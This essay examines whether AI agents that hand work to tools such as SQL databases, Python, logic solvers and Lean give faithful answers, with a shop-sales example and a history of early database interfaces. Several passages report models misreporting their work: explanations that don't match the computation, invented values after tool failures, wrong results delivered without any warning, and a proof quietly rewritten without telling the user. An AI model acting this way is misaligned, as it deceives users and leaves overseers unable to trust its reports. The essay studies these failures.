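# Whether delegating to tools makes AI agents' answers faithful or only harder to audit

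## What happens between a question and an answer when an agent uses a tool?

An AI agent is a language model with access to other software. The model alone can only produce text, so it uses the software to look things up, run calculations and change files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents as systems that use tools such as a memory, a web browser or a computer interface to pursue goals, which users often state in ordinary language. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his weblog in 2025 that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool can also be a search engine, a code interpreter, a database, or a solver for logical or mathematical problems.

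Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes how a model uses a tool. The developer gives the model a list of available operations and the form of input each one takes. To use one, the model writes a structured request, the tool call, which names the operation and fills in its inputs. Ordinary software, not the model, runs the request and sends back the output, the tool result. The model reads that output and then either makes another call or writes its answer. It receives only a description of the tool and the text the tool returns, never the code behind it.

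Databases are a good example of this exchange because both the request and the result are exact, and because people have long asked them questions in ordinary language. *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch, 1995) traces the first prototypes of such interfaces to the late 1960s and early 1970s. The best known, Lunar, answered questions about the chemistry of moon rocks.

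Most business databases consist of tables. Each row records one thing, such as an order, and each column records one property of it, such as its date. The schema describes the tables, their columns and the links between them. SQL is the standard language for querying such a database. An SQL query describes the rows to fetch, and the database determines how to fetch them. Often the answer requires a join, which pairs up rows from two tables. In an example from Androutsopoulos and colleagues, one table gives each employee's department and another gives each department's manager, so listing employees with their managers requires joining rows that have the same department.

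### Four orders in March

Suppose a shop keeps three tables. The customers table holds each customer's number and home region. The orders table holds each order's number, the customer's number, the date, the region of delivery, the amount in euros and the status. The payments table has one row for every payment received. In March 2026 the shop took four orders:

| Order | Customer's region | Delivery region | Amount (euros) | Status | Payments |
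|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | north | north | 100 | shipped | one |
| 2 | north | north | 50 | cancelled | none |
| 3 | north | north | 200 | shipped | two instalments |
| 4 | south | north | 80 | shipped | one |

A manager asks an agent what northern customers spent in March. She means customers who live in the north, and she doesn't count cancelled orders as spending. Orders 1 and 3 qualify, so the right answer is 300 euros.

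The agent gets there in three steps. In the formulation step it reads the schema and turns her question into a tool call, here an SQL query:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount_eur) AS total_eur
FROM orders AS o
JOIN customers AS c ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
WHERE c.region = 'north'
  AND o.status <> 'cancelled'
  AND o.order_date BETWEEN '2026-03-01' AND '2026-03-31';
```

The join matches each order with the record of the customer who placed it. The conditions after WHERE keep orders from northern customers, drop the cancelled ones and limit the dates. In the execution step, the database runs the query and returns one number, 300, under the heading total_eur. In the report step, the agent writes in prose that northern customers spent 300 euros in March.

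Execution is the dependable step, because the same query on the same data gives the same sum every time. That exactness is much of the reason for using a tool. Formulation and report are both translations done by a language model. The manager never mentioned a status column or said which of two regions she meant, so the model had to fill in both when it formulated the query.

Suppose the agent leaves out the condition on status. The database then includes order 2 in the sum and returns 350. Another manager might have wanted that figure, and the agent could not have learned from the database which figure this manager wanted.

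Or suppose the agent notices that the orders table already has a region column and uses it:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount_eur) AS total_eur
FROM orders AS o
WHERE o.ship_region = 'north'
  AND o.status <> 'cancelled'
  AND o.order_date BETWEEN '2026-03-01' AND '2026-03-31';
```

This query is shorter and tidier than the correct one, but it totals the orders sent to northern addresses, so it includes the southern customer's order 4 and returns 380. Dutta and Moharir (2026) give a similar case from business reporting in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*. An analyst asks which region earned the most per active customer, excluding trial accounts. The agent groups the figures by sales office or includes the trial accounts, but still confidently names a region.

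A third wrong total comes from a join. An agent might take spending to mean payments and join the orders to the payments table, but still add up the order amounts. Order 3 has two payments, so it appears twice in the joined table at 200 euros each time, and the total is 500. Experienced analysts make this mistake too. Google Cloud's *Understanding symmetric aggregates*, a documentation page for its Looker analytics software, gives an example with three orders worth 124.84 dollars in all. Joining them to a table of the items in each order raises the total to 223.44. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent*, list joins that multiply rows among common faults that "can silently invalidate results".

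The last error can occur even when the query is correct. The database returns 300 in a column labeled euros, and the agent tells the manager that her customers spent 300 dollars.

### Why nothing signals the error

All four are silent mistranslations, which are errors in the formulation or report step that produce a plausible answer and no error message. If the agent had misspelled a column name, the database would have returned an error and the agent could have tried again. But the database can't check whether a query matches what the manager meant.

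In *NL2SQL-BUGs*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined the wrong queries that CodeS, a language model built for writing SQL, had produced on two standard sets of test questions, Spider and BIRD. Of these, 168 of 170 on Spider and 658 of 667 on BIRD were valid SQL with the wrong meaning. Newer models write better queries, but there is little reason to expect the proportion to have improved. An agent that receives an error message can repair its query, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be those that triggered no message.

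More recent evidence supports this. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) audited DS-STAR, an agent that analyses collections of data files and repeatedly checks its own plan. It scored zero on 580 of 1,054 test tasks, and in 405 of those runs it delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting any failure. That is 38% of all the tasks, though the rate should be lower for everyday questions because benchmark designers choose hard tasks. One task called for two top-five rankings side by side. The agent joined them without specifying which rows matched, so it paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other and produced a well-formed table of 25 rows.

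An agent can go wrong when it reports a tool's results as well as when it queries the tool. *DataSpace* (2026), a benchmark for data agents, traced 136 failures by an agent running on the model Grok 4.5. In 71 of them, the agent went wrong while turning its results into the final answer, compared with 31 where it had misunderstood the task. In 60 of those 71, the agent already had the result it needed but added or omitted columns in the table it handed over. These errors are less serious than a false number, and a human reader would forgive some of them. Reporting gets harder when the tool returns nothing useful. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi and Kenzhebayev, 2026) found that models then gave a dishonest response 14.10% of the time, inventing either the missing value or a reason for not giving it.

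Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude handles 95% of the company's internal business analytics queries at about 95% accuracy. It says that none of its several layers of checks fully catches wrong answers that look plausible and that somebody uses without objection. The manager with the four orders faces the same problem. She asked because she didn't know the figure, so 380 looks as plausible to her as 300.

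### Three things called faithfulness

People who want agents to be reliable often ask for "faithful" answers, and the word covers at least three different relations.

One kind of faithfulness is between the question and the query. A query is faithful in this sense if it computes what the user wanted computed. Dutta and Moharir call such a computation "operator-faithful", meaning that its operations (the filters, joins and sums) preserve what the user intended. The query must match the user's intention and not only the wording, so 350 is an error even though the manager never mentioned cancellations.

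Faithfulness can also hold between the tool result and the answer. A faithful answer reports what the tool returned, even if that was nothing usable. This is close to the meaning in research on automatic summaries, where a faithful summary contains only what the source document supports. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from truth. One system in the paper summarised a news article about the London mayoral election and added the year, 2016, which was correct but not in the article. An agent does the same if it tells the manager that her customers spent 300 euros, "up from February", when the database returned only the March total. The comparison with February may be true, but nothing in the tool result supports it.

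The remaining relation is between the steps an agent shows and the steps that produced its answer. An account is faithful when the two match. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst case. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the attached explanation is the model's real reasoning.

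Each of the three can fail while the other two hold, as the four orders show:

| What the agent does | Faithful query | Faithful report | Faithful account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals by delivery region, shows that query, answers "380 euros" | no | yes | yes |
| Runs the right query, shows it, answers "300 dollars" | yes | no | yes |
| Runs the right query, answers "300 euros", explains that it added up the payments table | yes | yes | no |

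Models do give accounts that don't reflect how they reached their answers, so the bottom row is less contrived than it may look, even though an agent with the right answer has no obvious need for a false story. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write out an intermediate structure and then a decision that followed from it by a fixed rule. In a fact-checking task, the model answered a list of yes-or-no questions about a claim and then gave a verdict. The researchers changed some of the answers on the list and asked for the verdict again. Before the change, the verdict agreed with the model's own list in about 72% of cases on average, but it agreed both before and after the change in only about 49%. So in many cases where the list had seemed to support the verdict, the verdict did not depend on it. These were open models with any built-in reasoning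 mode switched off, and the gap largely disappeared when a tool worked out the verdict from the list. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a related finding that when models that do reason at length rely on a hint, they mention it less than 20% of the time.

A logged SQL query is better evidence than this kind of explanation because it is the exact text the database ran. It still doesn't show why the agent chose the delivery region. Users who can't read SQL will usually rely on the agent's description of the query, which can also be wrong. Dutta and Moharir describe a case in which the agent wrote in its rationale that it had excluded trial accounts, but the executed query included them.

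A correct answer doesn't establish any of the three. If order 4 had gone to a southern address, the delivery-region query would have returned 300, and the manager would have had the right figure by luck until the next month's orders came in. Dutta and Moharir looked for such cases by testing a small Claude model on 100 questions from BIRD. When the model wrote its queries directly, it got 20 answers right, but 11 of them rested on a computation that failed the researchers' checks. Twenty answers are too few to give a reliable rate, but they are enough to show that a correct answer can rest on a computation that fails such checks.

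An answer can pass all three tests and still be false. If a clerk typed 200 for an order worth 20, the manager will get a false total even if the agent runs the right query, reports the result honestly and documents it fully. Xu and colleagues describe a real case in which an OpenAI employee asked the company's data agent why use of one product feature had dropped in December. The agent traced the drop to a logging fault that had caused undercounting since mid-November. An agent that simply counted the recorded events would have passed all three tests and still mistaken the logging fault for a fall in use.

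Having a database do the middle step rules out some errors, such as mistakes in addition and invented orders. But the 380 euro figure is still wrong, and the manager who hears it has good reasons to believe it, because real software computed it from real records and the query is on file. Does delegating to tools make an agent's answers faithful, then, or only make their errors harder to audit?

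## Why would handing work to a tool make an answer faithful?

Without a tool, a model can write out intermediate steps and then an answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. The model generates both as text, and nothing forces the answer to follow from the steps.

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model was asked how many Lego sets John has left. He starts with 13 and sells some of them for 15 dollars each, then buys eight video games at 20 dollars each and has 5 dollars left. He needed 165 dollars, so he sold 11 sets and has 2 left. The model wrote that he earned 195 dollars, that he spent 160, and that he must have had 200 in total, but it answered 0, which none of those steps had produced.

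*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that a model's written reasoning can misdescribe how it got its answer, even though the steps usually read well. When researchers slipped an answer into the question as a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another experiment, researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59, and found that it partly relied on something like a memorised table of similar sums. When they asked how it had done the addition, it described carrying digits, as a school textbook would. Models also correct errors without saying so. For example, one might write that a triangle's longest side is 16, then use the right value, 13, a few lines later.

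These are older models, and Barez and colleagues relay other researchers' warning that hint tests can overstate the problem. Faithfulness also varies widely between models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a comparison of twelve open models whose faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method predicted the scores better than model size did.

When a Python interpreter runs a program and prints 7, the program caused that output. An agent can still ignore the output and answer from memory, but if it uses the output, the steps in the code are the ones that produced the number.

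### Running the steps instead of describing them

Lyu and colleagues based a method called Faithful Chain-of-Thought on this difference. A language model translates the question into a program, with English comments that break the question into smaller ones. A deterministic solver, which always gives the same output for the same input, then runs the program. The solver is a Python interpreter for arithmetic and, for household robots, a planner that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal.

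One of their problems concerns Claire, who makes a three-egg omelet every morning. How many dozens of eggs does she eat in four weeks? In the formulation step, the model writes a program along these lines:

```python
eggs_per_omelet = 3
omelets_per_week = 7
weeks = 4
eggs = eggs_per_omelet * omelets_per_week * weeks
dozens = eggs / 12
print(dozens)
```

In the execution step, Python computes 84 eggs, divides by 12 and prints 7.0. Lyu and colleagues' method stops there, because the test requires only the number. An agent would still have to tell the user that Claire eats seven dozen eggs.

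In Claire's problem, ordinary chain-of-thought gave the answer 84. The arithmetic was right, but the model didn't convert the total to dozens, as the question asked. Running code can't repair that kind of mistake. If the model had left the division out of its program, Python would also have printed 84. The example is therefore rather odd evidence for running code, since the improvement came from a better formulation of the problem.

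With Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, the method beat ordinary chain-of-thought on nine of ten sets of test questions. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 points for maths word problems, 1.9 for planning, 4.0 for questions that combine several facts, and 18.1 for working out family relationships from a short story. Codex is long obsolete, so the size of these gains is now mostly of historical interest. The results also don't show whether the benefit came from running the code or from the discipline of writing it.

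Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, separated the two. In their task, a model recovers a hidden formula one term at a time. At each step it receives the terms found so far and 32 rows of new data, and it must name the next term. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right. To find the term, the model has to work out what the known terms contribute to each row and cancel that contribution. The method stays the same as the formula grows, but the computation gets longer.

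With 127 terms already known, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 each found the next term in only 3 of 100 attempts without tools. When they could write and run code, Sol 5.6 succeeded in 50 of 50 attempts and Opus 4.8 in 49 of 50.

The researchers then ran an ablation, removing program execution to see whether it mattered. They took two small Qwen models that had just solved a step by running a program and gave them data for the next step. The models could still see the whole exchange, including the working program and its output, but couldn't run any code. Each could make a prediction and revise it up to three times. Neither got more than 0.4% right, about what guessing achieves.

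On this task, then, a correct program did not help until something ran it. This is good evidence for the central claim, but the task suits tools very well. The prompt defines exactly what a term is and which one to find, so most of the difficulty is in the computation. The manager's question about northern customers, by contrast, takes only one short sum, and the difficulty is in knowing what to add up.

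### What the guarantee covers

*LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to logic puzzles in three explicit steps. A language model translates the problem into symbols, a solver draws the conclusion, and an interpreter turns the conclusion back into an answer. The interpreter is either a set of fixed rules or another language model.

In one of their puzzles, Karen binge-watches every popular Netflix show, and she downloads a show if and only if she binge-watches it. "Black Mirror" is a Netflix show that she doesn't download. Is it popular? GPT-4 wrote each sentence as a logical formula. The formulas imply that Karen doesn't binge-watch the show, so it isn't popular. The system correctly answered "false".

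Pan and colleagues write that the reasoning is "guaranteed to be faithful as long as the problem formulation is correct". The solver's conclusion follows from whatever formulas it receives, but the formulation must be correct to ensure that the conclusion answers the user's question. In one error, GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and gave the solver a constraint that ranked Dan over Eve. A solver that receives this constraint will draw valid conclusions about the wrong ranking.

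The guarantee also doesn't cover the interpretation of the solver's output. In another example, the solver returns a list that numbers a convertible 1, a tractor 2 and a minivan 3. The interpreter has to turn this into the statement that the convertible is the oldest. If it takes 1 to mean the newest, the answer is wrong even though the formulation and the solving were both correct.

The guarantee doesn't cover facts that the model supplies from memory either. To decide whether a pear would sink in water, the model in Lyu and colleagues' method wrote down that a pear has a density of about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre and water a density of 1. The solver compared the numbers and returned "no", but it would have made the same comparison if the numbers had been wrong. The guarantee also excludes the English comments in the program, because the solver skips them. Lyu and colleagues did not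 enforce a match between comments and code in their main experiments, so a user who reads only the comments still has to trust the model's description of its own work.

How often did the condition hold? Pan and colleagues reported how many of the formulations ran at all, and how many of those that ran led to the right answer. When a formulation didn't run, Logic-LM fell back on chain-of-thought. These are the figures for GPT-4, before any attempt at repair:

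| Test set | Formulations that ran | Right answers among those | Logic-LM overall | Chain-of-thought alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (artificial deduction problems) | 100% | 83.2% | 83.2% | 98.8% |
| ProofWriter (artificial deduction problems) | 99.0% | 79.6% | 79.7% | 68.1% |
| FOLIO (logic problems written by experts) | 79.9% | 80.4% | 78.9% | 70.6% |
| LogicalDeduction (putting objects in order) | 100% | 87.6% | 87.6% | 75.3% |
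| AR-LSAT (law school admission puzzles) | 32.6% | 60.0% | 43.0% | 35.1% |

Delegation helped on four of the five sets, and it helped most where the reasoning was long. On ProofWriter, Logic-LM's lead over chain-of-thought was 7.1% for questions that needed no chaining of rules and 39.4% for those that needed the deepest reasoning. We would expect this if the solver does the long middle part of the reasoning and the model only has to translate the problem, which stays roughly equally difficult.

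In the PrOntoQA row, every formulation ran, but one in six led to a wrong answer. The solver is deterministic and its output needs little interpretation on these problems, so nearly all of those errors must be mistranslations. GPT-4 without a solver got almost everything right, so delegation here replaced a few reasoning errors with a larger number of translation errors that didn't stop the formulations from running.

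Error messages didn't help much with this. Logic-LM has a repair stage, in which the model sees the solver's error message and tries again. On FOLIO, this raised the share of formulations that ran from 79.9% to 85.8%, but the share of those that gave the right answer fell from 80.4% to 79.9%. On AR-LSAT, the share that ran rose from 32.6% to 39.8%, while the share of those that gave the right answer fell from 60.0% to 58.8%. Pan and colleagues explain that this feedback turns invalid formulations into valid ones, which may still be incorrect.

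### Multiplying the steps

The chance that an answer survives all three steps is a product. Write F for a right formulation, E for correct execution and R for a right report. Then

P(all three right) = P(F) × P(E given F) × P(R given F and E).

Suppose the model formulates 90% of questions correctly, the tool makes no errors, and the model accurately reports 95% of the correct results. Then 0.90 × 1 × 0.95 = 85.5% of questions pass through all three steps without error. Out of 1,000 questions, the model formulates 100 incorrectly and misreports the results of 45 others. The share of right answers can be slightly higher than 85.5%, because a wrong query sometimes returns the right number by luck.

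A perfect tool contributes a factor of 1, so it can't make up for errors in the steps before and after it. If the tool had been 98% reliable, the product would have been 83.8%, and replacing it with a perfect one would gain 1.7 percentage points. Raising formulation from 90% to 95% would then gain another 4.75 points. Improving the translations therefore keeps raising the product after the tool has little room left to improve.

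The formula also gives a rough rule for when to delegate. At these rates, a model that gets 70% of some kind of question right by itself should use the tool, and one that gets 95% right should not. GPT-4 was in the second situation on PrOntoQA. This rule considers only accuracy, and someone might accept a few more errors to have a query on file. Errors also accumulate when an agent needs several results to reach one answer. If it needs five, each with an 85.5% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all five will be right only 46% of the time.

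The word "given" means that the factors are conditional, so a success rate measured under other conditions may not belong in the product. An example comes from mathematics, where the tool is about as reliable as a tool can be.

### A tool that checks proofs

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small core program, the kernel, checks that each proof establishes its statement. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) point out in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that this check gives mathematical certainty about the formal statement, but not about whether that statement matches the intended problem.

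Suppose the shop's manager wants a proof that her takings minus refunds can never fall below zero. An agent could give her this:

```lean
theorem net_takings_never_negative (takings refunds : Nat) :
    0 ≤ takings - refunds :=
  Nat.zero_le (takings - refunds)
```

The first two lines state that, for any takings and refunds, the difference is at least zero. The last line is the proof, and Lean accepts it. But a shop that takes 2 euros and refunds 3 is a euro short, so the claim in prose is false. The proof passes because `Nat` makes both quantities natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Subtracting natural numbers in Lean has to return a natural number, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. The theorem establishes only that no natural number is below zero. With `Int`, which includes negative numbers, the same statement would be false and no proof of it would pass.

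This hazard occurs in practice. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems counting copies. The checkers raised 4,833 warnings, 796 of them about subtraction of this kind. Most warnings only mark a risk, and many will be harmless. In 398 cases, though, the checkers produced a mechanical certificate that the item was defective. Some of these statements were impossible to prove, and others rested on contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved.

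Aristotle, an AI system for proving theorems, seemed to have solved a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 124 in an online collection, but it had proved a weaker version than Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed that the Lean statement of the problem was too weak until Aristotle found a trivial proof of it.

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) tested one model that translated 488 competition problems into Lean and another that searched for the proofs. The published success rates were about 97% for the translator and 70.8% for the prover. Multiplying these rates gives an expected success rate of about 69% for the two steps together, but the actual rate was 34.8%.

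Both published rates were the wrong ones to multiply. The 97% came from a language model that judged the translations, but people who knew Lean accepted only about 66% of the same output. The 70.8% came from the collection's own Lean statements, many of which were much easier than the original problems, so faithful translations were harder to prove. Nobody had measured the chance of a proof *given* a right formulation, which is the rate used in the formula. After the researchers corrected more than 300 statements, the best pair of models reached about 70%.

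Models have improved a great deal since then, and the latest evidence on formulation is much more favourable to them. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a set of 161 small programming tasks. Each task has an English description and a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do, written by human experts. The audit found 80 of the specifications arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. Fifteen used "and" where the description called for "if", which is like writing "the list has entries, and return the largest" instead of "if the list has entries, return the largest". No program can satisfy the "and" version for an empty list.

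Agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 wrote programs and proved them correct against flawed specifications in 34, 33 and 24 cases, respectively. All of these proofs are valid, but none shows that the program does what the description required.

The agents wrote better specifications than the human experts had. In its best single run, Claude produced a defensible specification for 157 of the 161 tasks. Claude judged this itself, and the researchers inspected its verdicts. At that rate, the first factor in the product is about 97.5% for short and fairly exact descriptions. But 13 of the tasks had descriptions with more than one sensible reading, so an agent could translate them impeccably and still give the user something she didn't mean.

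Longer mathematics leaves more room for a mismatch. In *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026) looked at an unfinished Lean project based on a paper about sets of numbers. A theorem in the original paper needs an absolute constant, one number that works in every case. The Lean statement allows a different constant for each set. In Lean, this difference comes down to the order of a few symbols.

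Lean's basic check that a statement is well formed catches only some translations that change the statement's meaning. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, assembled 2,183 English statements with Lean versions and labelled the versions that had changed the original meaning. Lean's check caught 41.2% of those, and a language model acting as judge caught 63.3%. Their method, which compares what each version implies and what would imply it, caught 89.6%.

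### The Navier–Stokes proof

The most prominent case concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A famous problem asks whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) recounts that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that the answer is no if an outside force acts on the fluid, because the flow can develop a singularity in finite time. The company published a long proof in prose and a proof in Lean.

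Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the prose proof with the Lean proof and found that the arguments differ in places. One prose lemma bounds the first *m* derivatives of an output function using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input function. The closest Lean theorem requires *m* + 5, so it establishes a weaker result than the prose lemma claims. The prose also bounds an expression involving the fluid's pressure. The corresponding Lean bound contains an additional quantity and is derived differently.

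Neither mismatch affects the theorem. A proof that needs only a weaker lemma is still a proof, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. They state that they make no claim about whether the prose proof is correct. They object to inferring that the argument in the paper is right because Lean accepted the formal proof.

They use a problem from school algebra to show that Lean can accept a proof that differs from the user's argument. A user gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The faulty proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². ChatGPT used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the resulting proof, which is correct, but the user's own proof was still wrong. If the only test is whether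 Lean accepts the file, a model can pass by repairing or replacing the user's argument, and preserving the argument brings no advantage.

Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, a standard example of a problem no algorithm can solve. This result is about the worst cases and doesn't show how often a model will mistranslate an ordinary lemma. The audits are better evidence on that.

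Still, the Lean proof reduces how much a reader has to check, which chain-of-thought can't do. To find out whether the theorem is true, a mathematician can read the formal statement and the definitions behind it and decide whether they express the Navier–Stokes problem, instead of following more than a hundred pages of analysis. That takes expertise, but it is far less work than refereeing the proof. Similarly, when the answer comes from a database query, the manager only has to check whether a few lines of SQL match her question, not whether the addition is right.

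## What did early database interfaces teach about misunderstood questions?

Engineers built the first natural-language database interfaces for people who couldn't read queries, and so couldn't easily check whether a query matched their question. These programs used hand-written grammars and dictionaries where an agent now uses a language model, but they too could mistranslate a question without any warning. From the 1970s to the early 2000s, researchers tried several ways of preventing this. The most reliable was to refuse any question that the program couldn't match to the database word by word.

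### Lunar and its successors

*Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (Woods, 1978) describes Lunar, a system meant to let geologists query NASA's database of moon rocks without learning its codes. A geologist could ask for the average concentration of aluminium in high-alkali rocks without knowing that the database listed those rocks as TYPEAS. Lunar parsed the question, used rules to turn the parse into a small program, and ran it on a table of 13,000 chemical analyses.

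In 1971 Woods's team demonstrated an early version of Lunar to geologists at a conference. It answered 78% of their questions correctly. Clerical errors, such as miscoded dictionary entries, caused 12% to fail, and the other 10% failed because Lunar couldn't parse or interpret the sentence. *Evaluation of Natural Language Processors* (Tennant, 1980) gives the number of questions as 111, so Lunar answered about 87 correctly.

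But the team had excluded questions that the database couldn't answer and those that contained comparatives, which Lunar couldn't yet handle. Many geologists had asked their questions before anyone could tell them what the database contained. A typist entered the questions that were left after the screening. The 78% therefore measures how well Lunar handled free wording in suitable questions. People using it alone would almost certainly have done worse, because nobody would have removed their unsuitable questions. Woods acknowledges that Lunar was never tested in real operational use.

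Tennant describes a stricter trial of Ladder, an interface to a naval database. Its 13 users received a briefing pack and 90 minutes of training, which included a long discussion of the sentences Ladder accepted. They needed the training because Ladder could interpret "What is the distance between PECOS and Honolulu" (the Pecos was a ship), but not the same question without the first "the" or with the two names swapped. Two users made little or no progress, and the evaluators discarded their data.

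Tennant himself tested PLANES, an interface to the US Navy's records of aircraft flights and maintenance. He recruited 14 aviation students who knew the subject, and told them what kind of data was available but nothing about how to phrase a question. They typed 429 requests, 27 of which ran into unrelated software bugs. Of the other 402, PLANES handled 68.4% properly, gave inappropriate responses to 29.1% (about 117), and reported that it couldn't interpret the request in only 2.5% of cases (about 10).

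PLANES misunderstood questions because it was deliberately designed to tolerate sloppy English. It scanned each sentence for useful phrases, such as an aircraft type or a date, and ignored most of the grammar that connected them. It also treated nearly every input as a sensible database query. Its dictionary linked "perform" to maintenance work, so it misread "How many flights did plane 3 perform in May". When a student asked about the time taken for a flight from June 26 to June 30, PLANES replied with the time of day.

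When Tennant gave the students problems to solve, wrong answers accounted for less than 10% of the points they lost. Mostly they ran out of time, or failed to get the data and knew it. This suggests that the misreadings did fairly little harm, but the students had help that a manager with a question doesn't have. Their problems were blank tables and graphs, with labels that showed what kind of figure belonged in each space. From the labels, a student could tell that the time of day was a wrong answer, but not that a count was of the wrong events.

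### What users couldn't see

By 1995, when Androutsopoulos and colleagues surveyed the field, researchers had seen enough people use these interfaces to describe common failures. When a program rejected a question, users often couldn't tell whether it had failed to understand their wording or had no data on the subject. Some kept rephrasing questions about salaries when the system held no salary data. Others gave up on questions that would have worked with slightly different wording. Users also couldn't predict which wordings would work. One system, Masque, could list the capitals of countries "bordering the Baltic and bordering Sweden" but not of countries "bordering the Baltic and Sweden".

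Error messages didn't always help. In *Robust, cooperative and transportable natural language front ends to databases*, Sparck Jones (1988) gives the example of a user who asks whether a supplier called Jones manufactures green parts. The database covers supply but not manufacture. If the program replies that "manufacture" is not in its dictionary, the user may reasonably try "make" next.

Users also assumed that the programs had common sense, because a system that handled English sentences seemed intelligent. Most systems had no way to draw even obvious conclusions. Androutsopoulos and colleagues mention one that received the request "titles of employees in los angeles". It read "in" as the postal abbreviation for Indiana, interpreted the request as being about employees and states, and printed the state where each employee worked.

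Users can at least see that mistake, but the survey's most worrying finding was that a system could choose a reading the user hadn't intended, and the user might never find out. "Which minority and female applicants know Fortran?" can mean applicants who are both or applicants who are either. In both cases, the program returns a list of names that doesn't show which reading it used. A program can give both answers, but only if it detects the ambiguity. Parlance, a commercial system, did this for some questions. When a user asked for the average salary of two ethnic groups, it printed one table with a figure for each group and another with a single figure for both together.

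### The remedies of the time

The most direct remedy was back-translation, which turns the finished query back into ordinary language. TQA, an interface that answered town planners' questions about land, had a module that did this with its SQL. Users could read the reconstructed request and check whether its meaning had changed. Sparck Jones thought the problem of plausible answers to unintended questions was solved, because a program could always display the query or a paraphrase of it. Back-translation can expose errors made at any earlier stage because it starts from the query that the database will run.

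Its weakness is that the user has to understand the paraphrase. PLANES also showed one before each search, and Tennant found that it closely followed the structure of the formal query and was full of details about how the database was organised. PLANES was meant to spare its users those details. But a paraphrase in smoother English can hide the details that would reveal a mistake. Suppose the agent from the shop example totals orders by delivery region and then back-translates its query. The manager may notice the mistake if the paraphrase says "orders whose delivery region is north", but she will probably approve "northern orders in March", which reads better. User studies have since tested how often people catch such errors.

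Rendezvous, an IBM interface from the late 1970s, asked users to clarify unclear questions. If ordinary English didn't settle the matter, it switched to something more restricted, such as a menu. It also checked for words that marked a question as out of scope. In a database of parts and shipments, the word "managers" triggered a reply that there was no information on managers. Tennant notes that this strictness makes a program more likely to reject well-formed questions. Clarification also takes the user's time, and it doesn't catch questions that the program misreads but treats as clear.

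Some systems checked a question's presuppositions, the things it takes for granted. A user asked Loqui, a commercial interface, whether every person who worked on 20 projects worked on one called Hoscom. Nobody worked on 20 projects. In strict logic the answer is yes, because there is no exception, but Loqui replied that there was no such person, which researchers called a cooperative response. Sparck Jones describes Kaplan's method, which checked a question's presuppositions after a search came back empty. The user might have to wait for a large search to finish before learning that the question was faulty. More seriously, the check ran only if the search found nothing. All the wrong totals in the shop example (350, 380 and 500 euros) came from queries that found plenty of rows, so the check would never have run.

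Cooperative responses could also go wrong because the program had to guess what the user wanted. A traveller who asks whether American Airlines has a night flight to Dallas may be glad to hear of one on another airline. But if the program relaxes the destination instead of the airline, it will offer a flight to another city, such as Miami.

The remaining remedy was to restrict what people could ask. Pre, an experimental system, accepted only questions with one fixed grammatical pattern. Nlmenu replaced typing with menus, from which users picked phrases to build a sentence such as "Find color and name of parts whose color is red." After each choice, the program offered only phrases that it could process next, so users couldn't enter a question that it couldn't handle.

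Menus also helped by making users choose between possible meanings. Nlmenu, for example, listed "whose part city is" and "whose supplier city is" as separate choices. A similar menu would have shown the shop's manager that there were two regions. It would not have prompted her to exclude cancelled orders, because her sentence would have been complete without that condition. Long questions also became tedious to build, and the user had to do much of the translation herself.

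### PRECISE

*Towards a Theory of Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, by Popescu, Etzioni and Kautz (2003), starts from the view that people won't tolerate an interface that even occasionally misunderstands them. It compares such an interface to a computer mouse that usually works but sometimes sends the user to a random place. Their program, PRECISE, answered only questions that were easy in a sense they defined exactly, and it asked the user to rephrase the rest.

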